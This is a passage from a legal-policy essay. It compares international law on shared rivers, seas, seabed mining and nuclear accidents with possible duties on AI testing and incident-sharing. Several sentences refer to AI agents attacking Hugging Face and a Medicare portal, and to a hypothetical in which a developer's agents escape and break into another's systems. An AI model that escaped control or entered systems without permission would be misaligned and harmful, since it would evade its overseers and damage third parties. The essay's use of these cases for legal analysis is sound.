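| Assess | Article 206 | Study the likely effects of a planned activity if it has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harm | Whether a study exists, and its date |
| Notify | Article 198 | Immediately tell the states it thinks likely to suffer, once it knows of actual or imminent damage | When it knew and when it wrote |
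| Share information | Articles 200, 205 and 206 | Encourage the exchange of data on pollution, and communicate the results of its assessments | Whether the reports went out |
| Consult | Mainly river treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding | Discuss a plan with the neighbour and consider changes | Whether the talks came before the decision |
| Monitor | Article 204 | Watch the effects of the activities it permits | Its measurements |
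| Plan for emergencies | Article 199 | Develop joint contingency plans | Whether a plan exists |

Not all of these duties are simple to check. The duty to send a report is close to an obligation of result. The quality of the study behind it is judged by due diligence, and the Convention requires a study only "as far as practicable". Article 198 also leaves a gap, because it lets the state that discovers the damage decide which other states are likely to be affected.

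Article 199 of the Convention covers incident response. When pollution threatens or occurs, the states in the area must co-operate, as far as they are able, to remove it and limit the damage. They must also develop joint plans, which can settle in advance who raises the alarm and whose ships respond, so that states don't have to negotiate these points during a spill. Under a more detailed 1990 treaty on oil spills, a state with a serious spill can ask the others for equipment and technical support, and it normally pays for this help.

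### An order to exchange information

In October 2001 the British government authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make MOX, a reactor fuel of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive discharges, accidents and terrorist attacks. It accused Britain of refusing to share information and of relying on an inadequate environmental study from 1993. Ireland began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, to suspend the authorisation until the arbitrators could hear the case. The plant was due to start around 20 December.

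Lawyers call such a temporary order a provisional measure. The tribunal can make one if the arbitrators appear to have jurisdiction and if something is likely to damage a party's rights or seriously harm the sea before the arbitrators can act. The parties must obey the order even though nobody has yet decided which of them is right.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2001), in *The MOX Plant Case*, refused to suspend the authorisation. The arbitrators were expected to take over in early February. Britain had also promised that the plant would cause no extra sea transport of radioactive material, and that it would export no fuel before October 2002. But the judges called the duty to co-operate a "fundamental principle" in preventing marine pollution and held that it creates rights which they could protect in the meantime. Their rules let them choose a measure that nobody had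 requested. They ordered both states to start consultations at once, so as to:

- exchange further information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea;
- monitor those effects and the risks;
- devise measures against pollution where appropriate.

Each state had to report to the tribunal by 17 December, two weeks after the order. Seven judges, including Caminos and Yamamoto, wrote in a joint declaration that requiring immediate co-operation was the most effective measure the tribunal could have adopted. They hoped the consultations would lead to a common understanding of the science. The order came quickly, 24 days after Ireland's request, but it did not specify any document Britain had to hand over. Britain started the plant in December as planned.

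The arbitrators kept the order in force in 2003 and said that co-operation between the two governments had not always been as timely or effective as it could have been. They never decided whether Britain had broken the Convention. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland should have taken the dispute to the EU's own courts, and Ireland withdrew its claim the following year. By then the two governments had agreed on early warning of nuclear incidents and given Irish experts access to British monitoring data. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the order and how much from ordinary diplomacy.

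Ireland had also wanted the arbitrators to keep the plant shut until the two states adopted a joint plan to prevent, contain and respond to a terrorist attack. Article 199 covers a similar subject, but Ireland did not rely on it, and the claim was never decided.

### An order for a joint study

Two years later the Hamburg tribunal made a more detailed order. Singapore was reclaiming land in and around the Straits of Johor, which separate it from Malaysia. Malaysia asked the judges to stop the works at Tuas and on the island of Pulau Tekong. Singapore replied that no order was necessary because the arbitrators would be in place by 9 October 2003.

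The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2003) issued its *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* on 8 October. It found no urgent situation at Tuas. At Pulau Tekong, Malaysia's main concern was the filling of Area D. At the hearing, Singapore had offered to share information, hear Malaysia's comments and negotiate. It had also promised to take no irreversible step in building the stone wall around Area D until independent experts had finished a study funded by both states.

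The tribunal recorded these promises and ordered the two states to carry them out. They also had to appoint the experts promptly, agree on their instructions and have them report within a year on the effects of the works and possible remedies. The experts had to deliver an interim report on Area D as soon as possible. In the meantime, the governments had to exchange information regularly and consult on temporary measures in Area D, which could include suspending the work. The tribunal also ordered Singapore not to reclaim land in ways that might irreparably damage Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the sea.

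Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, stressed that the judges had not stopped the works and that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study after a meeting in August. The order therefore mainly turned Singapore's offer into a binding obligation with a deadline, so Singapore could no longer withdraw the offer if the talks went badly.

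The experts submitted their final report in November 2004, about a month late. They found some harmful effects and proposed ways to reduce them. The two governments settled the case in April 2005. Singapore agreed to change the shoreline of Area D and to pay about 374,000 ringgit (then roughly $100,000) for Malaysian fishermen's losses. The two states also agreed to monitor the waters together.

This case had the most successful outcome of those discussed here, probably in large part because of the joint study. Both governments had chosen the experts and agreed on their instructions, so neither could easily dismiss the findings as propaganda. But the experts recommended changes that Singapore could accept, so the case does not show whether it would have abandoned the project if they had recommended that.

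### A breach of procedure without proven harm

Argentina and Uruguay manage the River Uruguay under a 1975 treaty that created a joint commission (CARU). A state that plans works that could affect the river must first inform the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the works might cause significant damage to the other state. If they might, or if the commission cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour and supply the technical data. The neighbour has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate.

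Two foreign companies, ENCE and Botnia, wanted to build pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank. The dates of what Uruguay did next decided much of the case:

| | ENCE mill | Botnia mill |
|---|---|---|
| The commission asks Uruguay for information | By 17 October 2002 | By 16 November 2004 |
| Uruguay grants the first environmental permit | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |
| Argentina receives the environmental study | 27 October and 7 November 2003 | August 2005 to January 2006 |

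In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. Uruguay had sent the joint river commission nothing about the Botnia mill and only a summary written for the public about the other mill. It argued that the companies had described their plans to the commission, but the court held that the state itself had a duty to inform the commission. Uruguay also could not excuse itself by showing that its ministry had followed national law when it issued the permits.

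Uruguay also argued that the two foreign ministers had agreed on a simpler procedure in March 2004. The court accepted that states may replace a treaty's procedure for a particular project. But Uruguay never supplied the information it had promised under the new arrangement, so that arrangement did not release it from the treaty's procedure.

Uruguay's third failure was authorising construction during the negotiations. The treaty did not expressly forbid this in every case, but the judges reasoned that negotiations would be pointless if the planning state could go ahead before they ended. Foundations counted as construction, although Uruguay described them as preparatory work. The duty to wait ended on 3 February 2006, when both states accepted that the talks had failed. Uruguay could then build at its own risk, even after Argentina took the dispute to court. The treaty's ordinary time limits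 add up to 390 days, so Argentina could delay a project for about a year but could not veto it.

Argentina lost on the question of harm, by eleven votes to three. The judges held that general international law now requires a state to assess an industrial project that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. But each state decides what the assessment contains, in light of the project's size and likely effects. Uruguay also had to act with due diligence, which meant adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against private operators. Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had failed to do so, or that the Botnia mill, in operation since November 2007, had damaged the river.

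Argentina had also accused Uruguay of breaking a vaguer duty to "co-ordinate" measures through the commission to protect the river's ecological balance. The court classed this as an obligation of conduct, which each state must perform with due diligence. It called the duty crucially important but rejected the claim because Argentina had not convincingly shown that Uruguay refused to co-ordinate. Uruguay had bypassed the commission over two mills, but both states had long worked through it on water-quality standards. Under a general duty, a state can offset a serious failure with years of routine good conduct, which is harder when the duty is to send a particular document by a particular date.

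The court's only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken its duties. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Botnia mill, but the judges considered this inappropriate because Uruguay could lawfully have built it once the negotiation period ended. They also refused to order compensation or a guarantee that Uruguay would not repeat the breach.

Critics have called the court's division between procedure and substance artificial. Early notice lets a neighbour seek changes to a plan while they are still inexpensive to make, and nobody can know what Argentina might have obtained with it. Yet demolishing a working mill that had caused no proven damage would have been a severe penalty for late notice. A fixed payment for each missed step would have penalised the breach without demolition or proof of what Argentina had lost, but the treaty did not set one.

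The judgment had some practical effect. In July 2010 the two presidents agreed to set up a scientific committee within the commission to monitor the river, including the mill's discharges. ENCE had already given up its plan for Fray Bentos. The governments quarrelled again in 2013, when Uruguay let the remaining mill produce more.

### Failures to co-ordinate and to communicate

From late 2013 China built artificial islands on seven reefs in the South China Sea, covering almost 13 square kilometres. The Philippines challenged these works, among many other matters, in arbitration. China refused to take part, but under the Convention a party's absence does not stop the proceedings.

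In their July 2016 award, the arbitrators found that China had severely damaged the reefs. They also found that China had breached articles 123 and 197, because they had seen no convincing evidence that it had tried to co-operate or co-ordinate with its neighbours over the building works. Several neighbours had protested, and the arbitrators linked the lack of co-ordination to China's lack of communication.

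The second failure concerned the environmental assessment. Chinese officials had repeatedly said that scientists had studied the effects thoroughly, but neither the Philippines nor the arbitrators' own experts could find a study that met the requirements of article 206. The arbitrators asked China for a copy and received none. They could not say for certain whether China had made an assessment, but they did not need to know this to find a breach, because article 206 also requires a state to communicate the results, and China had not done so.

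Because the Convention treats communication as a separate act from assessment, the arbitrators could find a breach without knowing what was in China's files. A single duty to "assess and share" might have left them unable to decide. Separate duties to test and to report could work the same way against an AI company that claims to have tested a model but produces no report.

The finding on general co-operation is harder to reconcile with *Pulp Mills*, in which the International Court of Justice expected Argentina to prove that Uruguay had refused to co-operate. The arbitrators instead relied on the lack of evidence that China had tried to do so. The facts may explain most of the difference. A few letters to its neighbours could have rebutted the accusation against China, while Argentina and Uruguay had a joint commission that had been active for decades.

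China declared the award void and kept the islands. The arbitrators could not enforce the award, and China's refusal to take part ruled out the kind of joint work that led to a settlement in Singapore.

### No duty below a threshold of harm

The Silala is a small river fed by springs in Bolivia, half a kilometre to three kilometres from the Chilean border. Chile sued Bolivia in 2016 over who could use the water. By the time of the judgment the two states agreed on much of the dispute, including, as the American Society of International Law notes, that each had a right to equitable and reasonable use. They still disagreed about notification. Chile complained that Bolivia had neither notified nor consulted it about plans that included a fish farm, a weir and a plant for bottling mineral water.

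Neither Chile nor Bolivia had joined the 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, so Chile had to show that the duty existed in customary law. It relied on articles 11 and 12 of the convention. Article 11 requires states to exchange information about the possible effects of planned measures, without any minimum level of harm. The court found no state practice showing that this rule had become customary, according to the International Water Law Project's *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (2022). Both states accepted that article 12, which requires notice of measures that may have a "significant adverse effect", reflected customary law, but Bolivia argued that the customary duty arises only where there is a risk of significant harm to the other state.

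The International Court of Justice (2022) agreed with Bolivia. Chile had not shown, or even alleged, that any of the projects risked causing harm, and Bolivia had carried out few of them. So the court found no breach, though it invited the two states to keep consulting each other.

The threshold means that states do not have to notify each other about every small building near a stream. But the state that knows most about a plan also judges its risk first, and a neighbour that is not notified has little evidence to challenge that judgement. Tignino writes in *Prior Notification and Water Rights* that notification and consultation create the conditions for co-operation. If so, those conditions are missing under a high threshold until one state alone decides that the risk is serious enough. Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to the American state laws on AI incidents.

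The River Uruguay treaty partly avoids this problem by requiring a state to describe a planned project to a joint commission before it has finished studying the effects. The commission then makes a quick first judgement from that preliminary description. This works only if the state complies. Uruguay did not, but such a breach is easy to prove.

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

Greenhouse gases raise a different problem, because almost every state both contributes to the harm and suffers from it. Two courts have recently advised on what co-operation requires in that situation.

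In May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the marine environment, so the duties in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea apply to them. Under articles 197 and 200, among others, states must co-operate continuously, meaningfully and in good faith, both in making rules and in research and the exchange of data. The tribunal treated this as an obligation of conduct. Joining the Paris Agreement on climate change does not discharge it, because states must continue their efforts as the science and the danger develop.

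In a July 2025 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice found that states have a duty to co-operate in protecting the climate under customary law as well as the climate treaties. States may choose how they co-operate, but each must act in good faith and with due diligence. A state therefore cannot treat its contribution as purely voluntary and beyond judicial review.

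Both courts described the standard of due diligence as stringent, because climate change threatens serious and irreversible harm. The Hamburg tribunal had used similar reasoning about risk in its 2011 opinion on seabed mining. Each state's obligations also depend on its means. The International Court of Justice counted assessment, notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence. These elements make the general standard easier to apply, since a state that never assessed a major project would struggle to show it had taken proper care.

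The 2025 opinion may also weaken the distinction the court drew in *Pulp Mills*. A post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog argues that where a state's failure to act against emissions is itself unlawful, a procedural failure is no longer separate from a breach of due diligence. If later judges accept this, a state that skips a procedural step might face more than a declaration that it breached its duty. No court has yet tested the argument in a dispute between two states, and the claimant would still have to link the missed step to its loss.

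Advisory opinions do not bind anyone, including the body that requested them, although the Convention they interpret binds its parties and customary law binds states generally. The opinions can carry great weight in later disputes. In 2021 a chamber of the Hamburg tribunal relied on an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice when it rejected the Maldives' objections to a case brought by Mauritius. But neither climate opinion found any particular state in breach or ordered anyone to act.

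### Which failures the judges could establish

The table compares the steps at issue in the five disputes:

| Step | Case | Evidence the judges examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform a joint commission | *Pulp Mills* | The commission's requests and the dates of the permits | Breach |
| Notify the neighbour | *Pulp Mills* | The dates of the permits and of Argentina's receipt of the studies | Breach |
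| Notify the neighbour | *Silala* | Bolivia's projects, with no evidence that they risked harm | No duty |
| Wait during negotiations | *Pulp Mills* | Permits and building work before 3 February 2006 | Breach |
| Assess the effects | *Pulp Mills* | Environmental studies, expert reports and public consultation | No breach |
| Assess the effects | *South China Sea* | Official statements about studies that nobody could find | No finding |
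| Communicate the assessment | *South China Sea* | China's failure to supply a report, even on request | Breach |
| Co-ordinate generally | *Pulp Mills* | The two states' work through the commission | Refusal not proved |
| Co-ordinate generally | *South China Sea* | Neighbours' protests and no sign of an attempt | Breach |
| Exchange information and monitor | *MOX Plant* | Both states' arguments and Britain's promises | Order to consult; no ruling on breach |
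| Study the risks jointly | *Land Reclamation* | Singapore's offers and promises | Order for an expert study; no ruling on breach |

Duties to take steps that leave a dated document were easier to enforce. Claimants won four of the five claims about such steps that reached a final ruling, and the fifth failed because no duty applied, not because the evidence was unclear. One of the two claims of a general failure to co-ordinate succeeded, against a state that did not take part in the proceedings and apparently had no attempts at co-ordination to cite. Five disputes are too few to establish a firm rule, and governments choose which cases to bring. But the reasoning in *Pulp Mills* supports the same conclusion. The judges needed little more than a list of dates to find the procedural breaches, while the scientific evidence on harm was voluminous and contested.

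The table also shows that requiring a state to send documents may achieve little. If Uruguay had sent every document on time, listened to Argentina's suggestions in good faith and then rejected them all, it would probably have broken none of these procedural duties. Judges can use documents to check that a state followed the procedure, but they still need the tests of meaningful negotiation to decide whether it took the other side seriously.

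### Whether the disputed activity stopped

No tribunal in the five disputes ordered a complete halt to the disputed activity. The order that came closest required Singapore to avoid irreversible work in one area and serious harm everywhere. In July 2006, the International Court of Justice refused to stop construction of the pulp mills while the case was pending. Tribunals can go further, however. In 2015, a chamber of the Hamburg tribunal ordered Ghana to allow no new drilling in waters that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed, although it let existing work continue.

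The judges' reasons for not stopping the work depended on the stage of the case. At the provisional stage, the claimants had not shown that irreparable damage was likely before the full hearing. By the final judgment, the work was often complete. *Pulp Mills* took almost four years, and the period in which Uruguay unlawfully went ahead with the project had ended before Argentina filed its case.

Provisional orders came much faster, 24 days after the request in *MOX Plant* and 33 days in *Land Reclamation*. That is fast enough to affect a building project that takes years, but too slow to stop a company from publishing a model's weights the following week. A waiting period written into the rule, like the one in the 1975 treaty, is in force from the first day, and no one has to ask a court for it. But Uruguay ignored that waiting period, and the only penalty was a declaration four years later.

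## From duties of states to duties of companies

The two companies that planned the mills in *Pulp Mills* had no duties to Argentina under the river treaty, and Argentina could not have sued them in the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. A treaty on AI testing would likewise ordinarily bind only the governments that joined it, so OpenAI or Google would have no new duty until national law gave them one.

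International law can still make a state answer for its companies. Occasionally a company's act counts as the state's own. More often, the state breaches a separate duty by failing to control adequately what companies do.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The usual rules come from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the work of a UN body of legal experts. They are not a treaty. As Tams (2002) recounts, the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, and courts treat many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's, and if the conduct breaches one of its obligations. Conduct is attributable in four main situations:

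- A government body acts. If the US testing centre, CAISI, found a flaw in a model and kept it secret, its silence would be the conduct of the United States.
- A company uses governmental powers that the law has given it, such as a power to license its competitors' models.
- A company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

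The fourth situation arose in Iran, where militant students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice held that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the students were acting for the state. It became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages.

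Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they took place.

Ordinary commercial AI development falls well short of that standard. A government may buy a developer's products, invest in it or regulate it without becoming responsible for what it does. OpenAI chose and ran the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so those attacks were not acts of the United States. The attack on the portal would have been one if a US intelligence agency had told OpenAI to carry it out.

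### A state's own duty to prevent harm

Iran had also broken international law before it endorsed the students. Its authorities knew that the embassy was in danger and had the means to protect it, but did nothing. Iran was responsible for that failure regardless of who carried out the attack.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) applied similar reasoning to warnings. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held that Albania watched the channel closely and must have known about the mines, so it should have warned approaching ships. The court derived this duty from general principles, not from a treaty between the two countries. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two governments did not settle the debt until 1992.

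A state can therefore be required to warn others of a danger on its territory even if it did not create that danger. But Albania was watching the channel, whereas a government may not know about a flaw that a developer has found. The standard of due diligence determines how much a state must do to learn of such flaws and to make companies act responsibly. The fullest judicial explanation of that standard concerns deep-sea mining.

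### The 2011 opinion on seabed mining

No state owns the minerals on the seabed beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore for them only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, and only if a state sponsors it. The sponsor must be the company's state of nationality, and if another state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The Convention binds only states, so its rules apply to companies through the states that sponsor them.

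In 2008 the small Pacific state of Nauru sponsored the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru could not afford to mine the seabed itself, and feared that an accident could cost it more than it had. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for legal advice. The Chamber replied unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011).

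The Convention requires a sponsor to "ensure" that its contractor obeys the rules. The judges read this as an obligation of conduct, which requires the state to do its utmost. They then explained what due diligence demands:

- More care for riskier work. Exploration needs stricter control than prospecting, and mining stricter control than either.
- Regular review. A measure that was once sufficient may cease to be so when scientific knowledge improves.
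- Precaution. The state must act on plausible signs of danger even if the evidence is incomplete.
- Laws and administrative measures that make the contractor's obligations enforceable, which may include active supervision.

Rich and poor states must generally meet the same standard. Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, considers this especially important. The judges feared that companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries in states with weak rules, which would become sponsors "of convenience". AI developers could likewise move a subsidiary or a data centre to such a state. The judges made one allowance for poorer states, which must take precautions only according to their capabilities.

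A state cannot meet its duty merely by signing a contract with the company. The Convention expressly requires laws, and the judges also gave practical reasons. Such a contract may be secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the state has met its duty, and only the company could use it to hold the state to its obligations. If the United States had a comparable treaty duty over AI, its testing agreements with developers and the White House Accord would not be enough to meet it.

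The opinion was advisory, but sponsors acted on it. Germany and the Czech Republic already had seabed mining laws. Tonga, which had also sponsored a contractor in 2008, passed one in 2014, and Nauru followed in 2015.

### Damage that nobody pays for

The contractor must pay for all the damage its wrongful acts cause. The sponsor must pay only if it failed in its own duty and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. Suppose a contractor does $500 million of damage and can pay only $80 million. If the sponsor had good laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and $420 million remains unpaid. The result is the same if the sponsor was careless but better supervision would not have prevented the accident.

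Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The judges disagreed and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund. Later drafts of the Authority's mining rules have included a compensation fund.

Exempting careful states from liability gives governments a good reason to legislate, and the exemption probably mattered more to Nauru than any other part of the opinion. But it leaves victims to bear the loss. AI could produce a similar gap if a start-up's model disabled hospitals abroad and the start-up went bankrupt. A careful home state would owe nothing under these rules, so governments would have to arrange insurance or an industry fund beforehand to compensate the victims.

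### What seabed contractors owe

Seabed contractors have their own obligations. They must co-operate with the Authority in programmes that monitor the effects of mining, for example by comparing an area affected by mining with one left undisturbed. They must also report to the Authority every year and promptly report any incident that threatens serious harm to the sea.

Contractors owe these duties to the Authority, but their competitors also benefit. Under the Convention, contractors cannot treat data that the Authority needs for its environmental and safety rules as trade secrets, except for equipment designs. Since 2019 the Authority has published contractors' environmental data in an open database, so a company exploring one area can learn from a rival's measurements in a neighbouring area. An AI authority could publish test methods and descriptions of past incidents in the same way,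 but it would need a restricted channel for flaws that developers had not yet fixed.

The Authority can inspect a contractor's work and impose fines. If a contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, the Authority can suspend or end its contract. The contractor may first challenge these penalties before judges or arbitrators, but it must immediately obey an emergency order to stop harmful work. Few private companies are as directly subject to an international tribunal as these contractors are to the Chamber. States that have joined the Convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

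The system depends on companies needing a contract from the Authority. In April 2025, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that owns Nauru's contractor, applied to the US government for a permit to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Convention and has its own seabed mining statute. That July, the Authority's governing council asked its legal and technical experts to check whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. AI developers need no international permit, so a similar body for AI would have to control something they want, such as access to chips or large markets.

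### What binds states on AI today

No treaty in force imposes duties like these on states for AI. The closest is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members, and the EU's does not count towards those three because it is not a member.

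Even in force, the convention would require little co-operation on testing. Article 25 obliges the parties to co-operate in achieving the convention's purpose and to exchange useful information "as appropriate", including on risks that arise in research or in the private sector. It does not specify which events require an exchange or set a deadline for one. The convention also exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. If two parties disagree, they must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court without its consent. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act, so its ratification gives developers there hardly any new obligations.

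The United States and China have a newer and narrower arrangement. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a "communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

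Neither government appears to have published a text that obliges it to send a warning. An announcement that the two countries have agreed to establish a channel is weak evidence of a duty to use it under the standard the International Court of Justice applied to Bolivia's claim against Chile. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

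Experts disagree about how serious an incident would probably have to be to trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. American federal law has no such general requirement for AI developers, so the US government might learn of an incident from news reports.

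The channel may also be fragile. An earlier dialogue began in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against repeating. China's commerce ministry describes the first AI talks of 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), so a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

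### A treaty with a defined trigger

Governments have written a much more precise duty to warn of nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government had announced anything. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

| | Council of Europe AI convention | US–China channel | 1986 nuclear convention |
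|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | "Serious incidents", so far undefined | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety |
| Timing | None | "Promptly", in Bessent's account | "Forthwith" |
| Who receives the warning | Other parties, as appropriate | The other government | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Contact points | None for incidents | Not announced | Available at all times |
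| Disputes | Negotiation or another agreed method | No procedure announced | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |

The nuclear convention covers accidents at private plants as well as public ones, so a government can comply only if operators report to it. The convention also lists what the warning must contain, including the accident's time, place and nature. Under a companion treaty, a state may ask others for assistance. They must promptly decide and reply whether they can help, but they may refuse.

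States can still evade the duty to warn because the treaty sets no level of radiation above which a release matters for another state. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were harmless, so it is doubtful that the treaty required a warning.

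The sensors revealed the release, but an AI incident may leave traces only in the victim's logs, as at Hugging Face, or nobody outside the developer may notice it, as with the Medicare portal. A treaty on AI would therefore depend more on reports from companies. It could tie the duty to report to a trigger that is easier to check than "serious", such as an agent entering a foreign computer system without permission.

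### Applying the duty to prevent harm to AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that existing international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They combine the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, with the duty to protect life under human rights law. Their view of the principle goes further than that of the seabed judges, who saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Their conclusion would require governments to regulate AI, but it might not require developers to help one another.

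Writing on cyberattacks is closer to the incidents of 2026. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of experts, concludes that a state must exercise due diligence to stop anyone from using its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm other states. Most of the experts did not think this required a state to monitor its networks in advance. Some governments doubt that the duty exists, and Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule for cyberspace. Coco and Dias (2021) argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that no special rule is needed because older duties to prevent harm apply whatever technology causes it.

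The analogy with shared rivers and seas has several weaknesses:

- **Physical harm.** The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that cause damage through their physical consequences. Stolen data would not qualify. *Corfu Channel* states a broader principle, but it too concerned a physical danger.
- **Geography.** A state on a river knows which state lies downstream. A flaw in a widely used model may affect almost every country. The climate opinions partly answer this objection, because they found duties to co-operate over a harm that every state suffers.
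- **Measurement.** Scientists can measure what a mill discharges, but they disagree about how dangerous a model is. Under *Silala*, a state that sees no risk of significant harm need not notify anyone.
- **Secrecy.** Data on water flow seldom help an enemy, whereas a description of an unrepaired flaw is close to a weapon. The 2001 articles let a state withhold information vital to its security, though it must still share as much as it can.

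The analogy between states and companies works best for incidents in which an AI system has already crossed a border and someone is in danger. It supports a duty to share test results much less strongly, because an unreleased model may never harm a neighbour.

### Two developers and no treaty

Suppose that Developer A, in Country X, discovers a flaw in test software that Developer B, in Country Y, also uses. The two countries have no treaty on AI, and the developers have no contract with each other. Country Y's case against Country X depends on what happens next:

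| Event | Is it X's own act? | Has X broken a duty to Y? |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs its own copy and tells nobody | No | Probably not, because X does not know of the flaw |
| A tells X's regulator, which keeps the report secret | The regulator's silence is | Doubtful, because the danger lies in B's systems and not on X's territory |
| X's regulator learns that criminals in X are using the flaw against B, and does nothing | The regulator's inaction is | Quite possibly, if the harm is serious |
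| A's agents escape and break into B's systems, and X learns of it but neither acts nor warns Y | The break-in is not; the inaction is | Quite possibly, by analogy with *Corfu Channel* |

So customary law offers almost no help with the shared weakness itself. It becomes useful only once someone is causing harm from Country X's territory and the government knows or should know about it.

Country Y would also need a court with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance over disputes in general. Without a court, Country Y can protest or take countermeasures, suspending an obligation it owes Country X until the breach ends. Countermeasures would carry the same risk that Greece ran in the *Interim Accord* case.

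National law is a more practical solution. Country Y could require every developer that sells models there to warn the others of specified flaws, just as the EU applies its AI Act to foreign providers. If Developer A sold models in Country Y, it would then have a horizontal duty without any treaty.

But Country X may forbid the warning. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require the makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They also bar anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If Country X had such a rule, Developer A could warn the software's maker but not Developer B. It would then have to break one country's law or leave Country Y's market.

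## Industries where competitors must already co-operate

Legislatures have made competitors co-operate in several industries. The European Union requires chemical companies to share safety tests with their rivals. The United States has imposed similar duties on pesticide and medicine makers, and on the companies that run its electricity grid. Congress rewrote the duty on medicine makers because it had worked so badly.

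### Safety tests for chemicals

A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical in the EU each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its dangers. Many companies sell the same substance, and if each ran its own tests, they would pay several times for the same results and kill far more animals. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH, therefore forbids companies to repeat tests on vertebrate animals. A newcomer must ask the company that registered first for its results, and both must "make every effort" to agree on sharing them at a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory price.

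If the talks fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA, which judges how hard each company tried to reach an agreement. If the newcomer made every effort and the owner of the tests did not, ECHA lets the newcomer rely on the tests once it has paid a share of their cost. An owner that hands over the full study can claim an equal share of the cost in the national courts. An owner gains little by stalling, because its rival can get the tests anyway and the law sets the price.

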